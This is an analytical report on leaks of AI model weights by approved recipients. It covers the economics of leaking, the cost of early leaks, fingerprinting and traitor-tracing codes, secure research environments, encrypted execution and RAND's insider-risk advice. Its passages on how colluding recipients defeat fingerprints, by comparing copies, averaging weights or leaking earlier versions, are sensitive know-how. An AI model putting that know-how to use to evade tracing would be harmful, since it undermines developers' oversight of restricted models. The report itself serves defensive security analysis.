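Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward example for their own argument, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. The leak revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a fair vote might include the public. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, finds the historical record a stronger argument for acting alone than they do. Ellsberg's case is a poor guide to model leaks, because publishing weights does not normally expose official wrongdoing. The wider argument that society benefits when individuals spread new technology is harder to dismiss.

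*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a game theory essay on the problem, objects that the curse depends on people acting on their own estimates without considering what the others' silence implies. In one example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether publication would be good, and good and bad outcomes are equally likely at the start. If everyone acts on their own judgment and publication would be harmful, someone publishes 99% of the time.

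A rational person would take the others' silence as a warning. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, their silence would no longer show what they thought. The stable solution is for each person who favours publication to publish only some of the time, about 15% in this example, which reduces the chance of a harmful publication to 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 2%, so even rational recipients would do much better by consulting one another.

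Real people seem to fall short of this standard. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, and finds that people usually acted alone too often. They were more cautious when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they were reluctant to bear sole responsibility for a bad result. A recipient who knows that thousands of others have the same files may feel less of this reluctance.

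Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often contain the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite possible side effects, because later tests exist to catch them. A leaked model goes through no comparable tests before people use it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

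### The leaker's choice

A recipient may also want something other than the public good. A simple model of the choice adds the rewards and subtracts the expected penalty:

value of leaking = credit + perceived public benefit − (chance of punishment × its severity)

The public benefit here is net of the harm the leaker expects, and the person leaks if the total is above zero. The surveys of office workers found only a weak link between expected punishment and rule-breaking, so the punishment term may influence people less than the formula implies.

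An expected public release limits both the benefit and the harm of a leak to the days that remain, but not the credit for being first. Bostrom and colleagues note that scientists win honours for precedence, and leakers may value it too. If the release is d days away, the total becomes:

value of leaking = credit + (daily benefit − daily harm) × d − expected penalty

In an invented example, two recipients each face an expected penalty of 4 units. An enthusiast doesn't want credit but thinks each extra day of public access is worth 0.1, so they leak only if the release is more than 40 days away. A status-seeker values being first at 5 and thinks each extra day does 0.1 of net harm, so they leak only if the release is less than 10 days away. The two would behave more alike if people expected milder punishment for leaking close to a release, since the enthusiast would then need less benefit to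 act.

With many recipients, the likeliest leaker is the person with the highest total across the traits that encourage leaking, who need not be extreme in any one of them. Suppose the desire for credit, the belief in public benefit and indifference to punishment vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Among 1,000 people, the person with the highest total would, on average, be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, or roughly in the top 3%. Looking for one dominant motive could therefore be a mistake, even if the leaker confesses fully.

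### What an early leak costs

The harm done by a leak depends partly on how soon other people would have obtained a similar model anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this wait by assuming that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, by building, buying, stealing or downloading one. A group's λ is the sum of its rates for the separate routes, and its average wait is 1 ÷ λ. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

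If a model leaks D years before its planned release, the average extra time each group gets with the capability follows from the same assumption:

extra time = (1 − e^(−λD)) ÷ λ

A leak one week early gives both adversaries and defenders almost exactly one extra week. A leak one year early gives adversaries 7.7 extra months and defenders 8.6, because adversaries are more likely than defenders to have found a substitute in the meantime. Opportunistic attackers with no other route gain the full year, so their behaviour may affect the harm from a leak more than the behaviour of the best-equipped adversaries does.

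A leak can do more damage if the developer is using early access to give defenders a head start. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The defender puts protection in place at rate μ, and τ is the time until release. With his illustrative μ of 2.5 a year, the adversary's λ of 0.95 and a τ of one year, the chance is 70%.

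Commey leaves out leaks by the selected recipients, but they are easy to include. The rates at which the adversary could get the model by separate routes add up, so λ becomes λ + nr. With 1,000 people leaking at 0.1% a year each, the chance of a head start falls to 56%. At a combined rate of one leak a week, the simplest estimate for LLaMA, the chance is less than 5%. However, inviting fewer recipients would leave more systems without early protection, so the smallest group is not necessarily the safest.

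The best available measurement of delay concerns cybersecurity. According to Commey, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that leaking a new closed model might give the public similar cyber capabilities months earlier, rather than years. But Commey warns that the gap between release dates does not measure how long a particular attacker would need to obtain and use a model.

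### Measured values and guesses

| Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|
| Number of people with the files | Reported for Stable Diffusion's approved researchers, but not for everyone with access |
| Leak rate per person | 0.1% is an example, and Grimes's rates come from scandals outside AI with rough headcounts |
| Independence of recipients | Assumed, although experiments show that people influence one another |
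| Errors about public benefit | The bell curve is assumed, but experiments have measured the tendency to act alone too often |
| Credit and penalty | Invented units |
| Time to a substitute | Commey's rates are illustrative, and the cybersecurity gap measures something related |

Developers could estimate the leak rate better from releases that did not leak. If n people hold a model for t years without a leak, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ (nt) per person per year. If 100 people had held GPT-SW3 during its six months of restricted access, the limit would be 6%, but the number of recipients is not public. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 person-years without a leak, so several developers would probably have to pool their records.

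## Tests of measures against recipient leaks

Researchers have shown that a developer can often work out which recipient's copy a leaked model came from, but not that this stops anyone from leaking. For most other measures, engineers have likewise tested whether the technology works, but there is no known trial of whether recipients leak less because of it.

### How a fingerprint identifies a copy

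Only a fingerprint, a hidden mark that differs in each recipient's copy, can show who leaked a model. Many researchers use "watermark" for any hidden mark, including marks that all copies share. *EmbTracker* (2026), a paper on models that several organizations train together, describes shared marks as inadequate for tracing.

Tracing a copy takes four steps:

1. The developer gives each recipient a code, such as a string of 0s and 1s, and keeps a private list of who has which code.
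2. It makes small changes to each copy, either to store the code in the weights or to make the model give unusual responses to secret prompts.
3. If a copy leaks, the developer reads the code from the file or sends the secret prompts to the model.
4. It looks for the recipient on the list whose code matches.

A code of 9 bits has 512 possible values and a code of 10 bits has 1,024, so a developer with 1,000 recipients needs at least 10 bits. But this leaves only 24 codes unused, and misreading a single bit would nearly always point to an innocent recipient. With 64 random bits, the codes are so sparse that an unrelated model is very unlikely to match anyone on the list:

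chance of a false match = 1,000 ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 in 10¹⁷

The extra length also makes it possible to tolerate some damaged bits. If the developer accepts a match with up to five wrong bits, the chance of a false match rises to about 5 in 10 billion, which is still negligible. These figures assume that an unrelated model's bits behave like coin tosses.

Secret prompts are useful when someone runs a leaked model as an online service and the developer cannot get the file. After a leak like LLaMA or Miqu, the developer can download the file like anyone else and use either method.

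### Recipients who compare copies

Recipients can defeat a simple code by comparing their copies. Suppose one recipient has the code 0011 and another has 0101. The codes differ in the two middle positions, so the recipients can locate those parts of the mark. They can then choose either value in each of those positions and produce 0001, which may be an innocent third recipient's code. They cannot find the first and last positions this way because their copies agree there.

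Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced traitor tracing in 1994 for a similar problem in pay television. Subscribers' decoders held different sets of keys, and several subscribers could combine their keys to build a pirate decoder. The researchers showed how to distribute the keys so the broadcaster could trace a pirate decoder to at least one of the people who built it, provided the group was not too large.

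In 2003, Gábor Tardos published an efficient code for marking copies. For each position in the code, the developer secretly decides how common a 1 will be, then draws each recipient's bit at random with that probability. When a copy leaks, each recipient gains points where their bits match it and loses points where they differ, with more points for matching a rare value. An innocent recipient's points tend to cancel out, while the colluders' points add up.

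Tardos's code guarantees that the developer will very probably identify at least one member of a group of up to c colluders, and will very rarely accuse anyone innocent. It cannot guarantee to identify the whole group, because some members may have contributed almost nothing to the leaked copy. The original version needs a code of about this length:

positions = 100 × c² × ln(n ÷ ε)

Here n is the number of recipients, ε is the accepted chance of accusing someone innocent, and ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 recipients, three colluders and an ε of 0.1%, the code needs about 12,400 positions. Doubling the number of colluders makes the code four times as long, but going from 1,000 recipients to a million makes it only 50% longer. Later researchers have shortened these codes considerably.

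The guarantee assumes that colluders can change the mark only where their copies differ. With model weights, they can also blend several copies by averaging the numbers. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as a widespread weakness in fingerprints for image generators. The blended model works, but its mark does not reliably match any of the recipients who made it. The paper proposes preparing the copies so that blending them gives a poor model, which prevents the attack instead of tracing it. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies jointly trained models, also finds that putting a different mark in each copy is not enough to withstand collusion. It adds that a participant could leak a less protected version from an earlier round of training.

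Collusion takes planning and at least two copies of the model. An employee who uploads a model on impulse usually has only one, so a simple code might well be enough to trace the kind of leak Mensch described.

### Experiments on language models

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) tested how many secret prompts a model can learn without getting worse. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of a prompt and an unusual response. They chose each response by setting aside the most likely next words, which together have 80% of the probability, and picking one of the next three at random. After "The sky is", for example, they might exclude "blue" and "clear" and pick "vast". Such a response stands out but is still sensible enough for the model to learn easily.

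The researchers put 24,576 such pairs into the model without a significant loss of quality. An earlier method, which paired ordinary English prompts with completely random responses, noticeably damaged the model after 256. Prompts made of random fragments do less damage, but someone hosting a stolen model could recognize and block them.

More pairs let the developer be more confident that a match is real. If an unrelated model gives the chosen response to each prompt at most a third of the time, and the developer requires matches on 20 of 30 prompts, the chance of a false match is at most about 0.13%. Requiring 200 of 300 reduces that chance to less than 1 in 10²⁸. Having many pairs also helps when a developer tests somebody else's service, because each test may reveal the prompt it uses.

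After further fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions, the model still gave the right response to 77% of the secret prompts when there were 1,024 of them, and to more than 60% when there were 8,192. When the researchers left out the steps that protect the model's general abilities, it gave the right response to 97% of the 1,024 prompts, but its average score on a set of benchmarks was 58.0 instead of 61.1.

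Nasery and colleagues also simulated three recipients pooling their copies of a model that 2,048 people had received. Each copy had a 24.3% chance of containing any given secret prompt, so about 1.4% of the prompts would be in all three copies. With 2,048 prompts, the three copies would give the same marked response to about 29, and an innocent recipient's copy would contain only about seven of those. The simulated developer identified a colluder almost every time once there were more than about 2,048 prompts. The number of prompts needed rises steeply with the number of colluders, but the researchers expect large groups to be rare because running several models for every request is expensive. That reasoning applies more to a paid service than to a public leak, where the colluders could blend their copies once and upload the result.

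*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) addressed leaked files more directly and cited the LLaMA and Miqu leaks as motivation. It tested five mixture-of-experts models with about 7 to 30 billion parameters. In these models, as in gpt-oss, a component called a router chooses which experts process each fragment of text. In a marked copy, a secret prompt makes the router choose a particular expert, and that choice represents one symbol of the recipient's code.

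The standard code has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, codes. The researchers train 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each symbol in each position. To make a copy for a new recipient, they add the 16 sets that spell out that recipient's code. Training on a single graphics processor took 1.3 hours for one model and 2.1 hours for another. Each new copy then took 0.6 or 3.2 seconds. A developer could therefore mark copies for thousands of applicants without training a separate model for each.

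The developer can read the code from a leaked file by giving the model the secret prompts and watching which experts it uses, or by subtracting the original weights and checking which of the 64 sets of changes remain. Both methods identified the right recipient every time in tests with unaltered copies and up to 10,000 recipients. Using only the model's answers to 128 queries per copy recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials.

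The mark also survived most of the changes that people commonly make to models:

- **Quantization:** with a widely used method, every symbol was still readable at 4 bits and at 3 bits. At 2 bits, the models had become nearly useless, but the developer could still read the code from the weights.
- **Fine-tuning:** watching the experts still recovered at least 98% of the symbols. But the researchers trained for only 300 steps with two examples at a time, far less than a serious fine-tune.
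- **Deleting parts of the model:** this removed some of the experts that the code relied on, but subtracting the original weights still revealed every recipient.
- **Averaging copies:** with 1,000 recipients, the developer identified every member of groups of up to eight. With 10,000 recipients the limit was five, and a shorter code failed even for two.

Averaging copies weakens the code but does not erase it. If two of eight colluders share a symbol in one position, the weight changes for that symbol appear at a quarter of their usual strength. The developer then looks for a group of recipients whose codes would produce all the observed strengths. But the code has only 16 positions, far fewer than Tardos's original guarantee requires, so these results may not hold if colluders combine their copies in another way.

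The marked models kept an average of 96.9% of the originals' accuracy across four kinds of task. Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible, but that description fits the worst results less well. Moonlight, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on school mathematics, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7% to 38.3% on reading comprehension. A customer paying for early access might object to losses of that size.

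Hobbyists also merge leaked models with different ones, as they did with Miqu. Nasery and colleagues discuss merging as a separate risk and propose ways to counter it. The closest test by Liu and colleagues averages copies of one model. But merging and later fine-tuning don't matter much after a public leak, because the developer can usually get the file the leaker first posted, and the mark then only has to survive what the leaker did before uploading that file.

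### From a copy to a person

A fingerprint does not prevent copying, and it deters only recipients who know about it, expect the developer to act on it and think their copy might become public. Carmine Caridi apparently did not think his would. The LLaMA leak gave recipients little reason to expect consequences, since its traceable download link led to no known penalty.

A fingerprint can deter leaks only if recipients know about it, but a cautious leaker who knows about it may try to remove it. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to tell recipients that their copies are marked but not how.

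Even a perfect match identifies only the copy that leaked. In the earlier example of 40 customers with 25 employees each, six bits can distinguish the customers, and a match narrows the search from 1,000 people to 25. To narrow it further, the developer depends on the customer's access records and willingness to investigate. Giving each employee a different code would take 10 bits, but it would help only if each had a separate copy, and a team often shares one copy on a server. The developer also cannot tell from the match whether an employee leaked the file or an intruder stole it.

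Testing deterrence directly would take a very large trial. Suppose a developer told half its recipients about the fingerprint, and this cut the chance that each would leak from 0.1% to 0.05%. The developer would need about 47,000 recipients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting unapproved copies on recipients' own machines would be more practical, since such copies are probably much more common than public leaks. However, a measure that reduced unapproved copying might not reduce public leaks, or vice versa.

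### Ways to give access without usable files

A developer can prevent most recipient leaks by not handing over the weights in a usable form. The main ways to do this differ in cost and in the research they rule out.

| Method | What a recipient could leak | Main cost | Work it prevents or restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers, or a login | Delay over the network, and the recipient's data goes to the developer or host | Examining or changing the weights, unless the developer offers tools for it |
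| Secure research environment | Results taken out of the environment | Computers and staff to review what leaves | Using unapproved software, or data that cannot leave the recipient's premises |
| Encrypted execution on the customer's hardware | Files that are useless without the key | Suitable processors and a system for checking them | Examining or changing the weights, unless the approved software allows it |
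| Altered weights such as Taylor Unswift | A complete but slower model | Responses about 4 to 9 times slower | Common methods of fine-tuning, and study of the hidden weights |

Hosted access is the simplest of these and is already common for restricted models. OpenAI used it in 2023 to give outsiders access to its most capable models, according to VentureBeat, and Anthropic used it for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. People can still share or misuse a login, as the Mythos group did, but they cannot post the model itself as a torrent.

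Developers still let some customers host models themselves, as Mistral did with Mistral Medium 3 in 2025. Liu and colleagues expect this to become more common because mixture-of-experts models need less computing power. None of the releases compared earlier is known to have used a secure research environment or encrypted execution.

A **secure research environment** lets researchers study a model's internals without giving them the weights. They work on computers that the developer controls, and the developer limits what can leave them. For its higher security levels, RAND recommends hardware that caps the rate of output. With a cap of 1 GB a day, a 140 GB model would take 140 days to copy, although a 4-bit version would take only 35. The cap would also obstruct legitimate work. In a model with Llama 2 70B's structure, the main internal values for one token of text take up about 1.3 MB, so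 a researcher could export the values for only about 760 tokens a day. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by analysing the data inside the environment and exporting only the results.

Some experts whom RAND interviewed thought such caps were extremely useful and did little to limit legitimate work, while others thought the caps were ineffective and would seriously harm that work.

**Encrypted execution** (also called confidential computing) lets the customer run the model on its own machines without being able to read the weights. The weights stay encrypted in storage. Before the developer releases the key, the processor provides a signed report showing that it is genuine and running approved software. Once it has the key, the processor decrypts the weights in a protected area that even the customer's administrators cannot normally inspect. Ordinary encryption has no such protected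 area, so anyone who can decrypt the weights to run them can also copy them.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024. It would suit a customer who wants to use a model on private data better than a researcher who wants to modify the model. It would also stop an enthusiastic employee more reliably than a skilled intelligence agency, which might be able to attack the processor.

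### How Taylor Unswift alters the weights

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, tried to let people run a model without revealing some of its weights. Many layers of a language model add a stored number b to an input z, apply a fixed curve to the result, and multiply by a weight W. The method replaces the curve with a Taylor series, a sum of simple powers that imitates the curve near a chosen point z₀:

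W × curve(z + b) ≈ Θ₀ + Θ₁(z − z₀) + Θ₂(z − z₀)² + …

The developer calculates each Θ from W, b and the shape of the curve, then publishes the Θ values instead of W and b. In a simplified example, the curve is eᶻ, W is 2, and b and z₀ are 0. The first three Θ values are then 2, 2 and 1. For z = 0.5 they give 2 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.25, close to the exact answer of 3.30. More terms improve the accuracy but take longer to calculate.

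Wang and colleagues tested the method on three models. With enough terms to preserve quality, Llama-3-8B took 0.134 seconds per fragment of text instead of 0.031, and Mistral-7B took 0.262 instead of 0.030. A 500-fragment answer from Llama would take 67 seconds instead of about 16. Accuracy hardly changed, with Mistral-7B averaging 46.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 46.1% for the original.

They then tried to rebuild the hidden weights. Starting from random values, they trained Mistral-7B's hidden weights on data from the benchmarks, but the model's average accuracy reached only 7.8%. They also tried to train Llama-3-8B's hidden weights to imitate the original model's answers, and this failed too. These tests show that the weights are hard to relearn from scratch. The tests are weaker evidence that the weights are secret, because a determined person would probably start from the published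 values, which depend on the hidden ones.

A more basic limitation is that a recipient could upload the altered model, and anyone who downloaded it could run it at reduced speed. Wang and colleagues intended the method for people who want to try a model before applying for the real weights, and they recommend watermarks for approved recipients. The method therefore offers little protection against recipient leaks, which begin with someone the developer has approved.

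### RAND's advice on authorized insiders

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, drew on interviews with 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The report proposed five levels of security. It called insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at the second level and included protection against them from the third level upwards.

For the third level, RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access, letting them work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and having at least two independent layers of security. It also recommends requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and telling employees that the company monitors how they use the weights. The notice might deter an employee who would otherwise expect nobody to check.

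The experts disagreed most about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is very small, such as the low tens. Others thought such a reduction was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better software can ease the conflict by letting engineers run experiments without being able to read the complete weights, so fewer people could copy them.

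Two parts of RAND's advice are particularly relevant to enthusiasts. RAND attributes much of the risk from insiders to people who mean no harm, though it mainly means mistakes and careless habits, not deliberate publication. It also warns that a spy can pose as someone who shares an employee's ideals. A well-meaning employee who thinks their company should be more open might hand over weights to a spy who claims to agree.

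More recent RAND guidance is similar. An undated RAND list of controls recommends encrypting weights and limiting access by role and privilege. A later RAND report, on protecting the know-how behind models, says many leading developers may already follow the practices its lower levels require. These recommendations are based on expert judgement and experience of other security problems, not on trials with model recipients.

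### Recipients, deadlines, contracts and credit

Developers can also change who receives a model, for how long and on what terms. No known controlled test has examined whether any of these changes reduces leaks of weights.

The case for **fewer recipients** is based mostly on the leak-risk formula described earlier. A developer that removes strangers from its list and keeps long-standing partners may reduce the risk more than the formula implies, but it may also exclude some of the most useful testers.

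**Shorter early access** has a similar effect in theory. If 1,000 people leak at a combined rate of once a year, the chance of a leak is 39% over six months and 8% over one month. But LLaMA and Stable Diffusion both leaked within two weeks. If the danger is greatest when a model is new, cutting the period from six months to one mostly removes months when a leak is less likely.

A shorter early-access period also leaves less time to use the AI model for defence. Under the illustrative rates in Commey's model, a selected defender has a 70% chance of a head start with a year of early access, but only 18% with a month.

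**Contracts** can require a customer to keep the weights on one server, record who copies them and report a leak promptly. Making the customer pay for a leak gives its managers a reason to supervise their staff. How such terms affect the staff is uncertain, because the workplace surveys studied much less serious breaches. Contracts probably work best together with fingerprints, because a fingerprint identifies the customer whose copy leaked and the contract obliges that customer to answer questions about it.

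**Public credit for testers** would give people who want status a permitted way to get it. When a developer releases a model that has not leaked, it could name the individuals who tested it. OpenAI named its partner organizations for gpt-oss, but naming a company gives little status to the engineer who did the work. Credit would not satisfy someone who wants the public to have a model the developer plans to keep closed, and publishing the names before release would tell spies whom to approach.

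**Faster release** makes a leak less useful to the public, but the leaker still gets credit for being first, as in the earlier model of the leaker's choice. A developer could also send the files to partners only shortly before launch, though this would give them less time to prepare.

### When a developer might accept the risk

If a developer plans to publish a model next week, strict protection may do more harm than a leak would. Researchers confined to hosted access could miss faults that only someone with the weights can see. A leak might mean less publicity and less time to prepare, but the developer could reasonably send out marked copies and accept a small chance of an early release.

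This argument is weaker if the purpose of early access is to decide whether to release the model at all, as it was for GPT-SW3. If testers find a reason to cancel a release, a model that has already leaked remains public. Suppose an early leak does 1 unit of harm for each of the 10 days before the planned release, and there is a 1% chance that testers will find a danger serious enough to cancel it, in which case a leak would do 10,000 units of lasting harm. The expected harm of a leak is:

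0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 110 units

Nearly all of this comes from the unlikely case. With these invented numbers, a developer that ignored the chance of cancellation would estimate the harm at only 10 units.

For a model that could help people cause grave harm, tracing is a poor safeguard, because the developer can identify the source only after the files are public. Vetting and contracts are also not enough if even one careless recipient is unacceptable. Such a model should stay on machines the developer controls, with hosted access for most users and a secure environment for the few researchers who need to examine the weights. Encrypted execution might eventually let more organizations run the model on their own premises. These restrictions would make some useful research slower or impossible, but a developer could reduce that loss by giving researchers the files of a smaller, less dangerous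 model.
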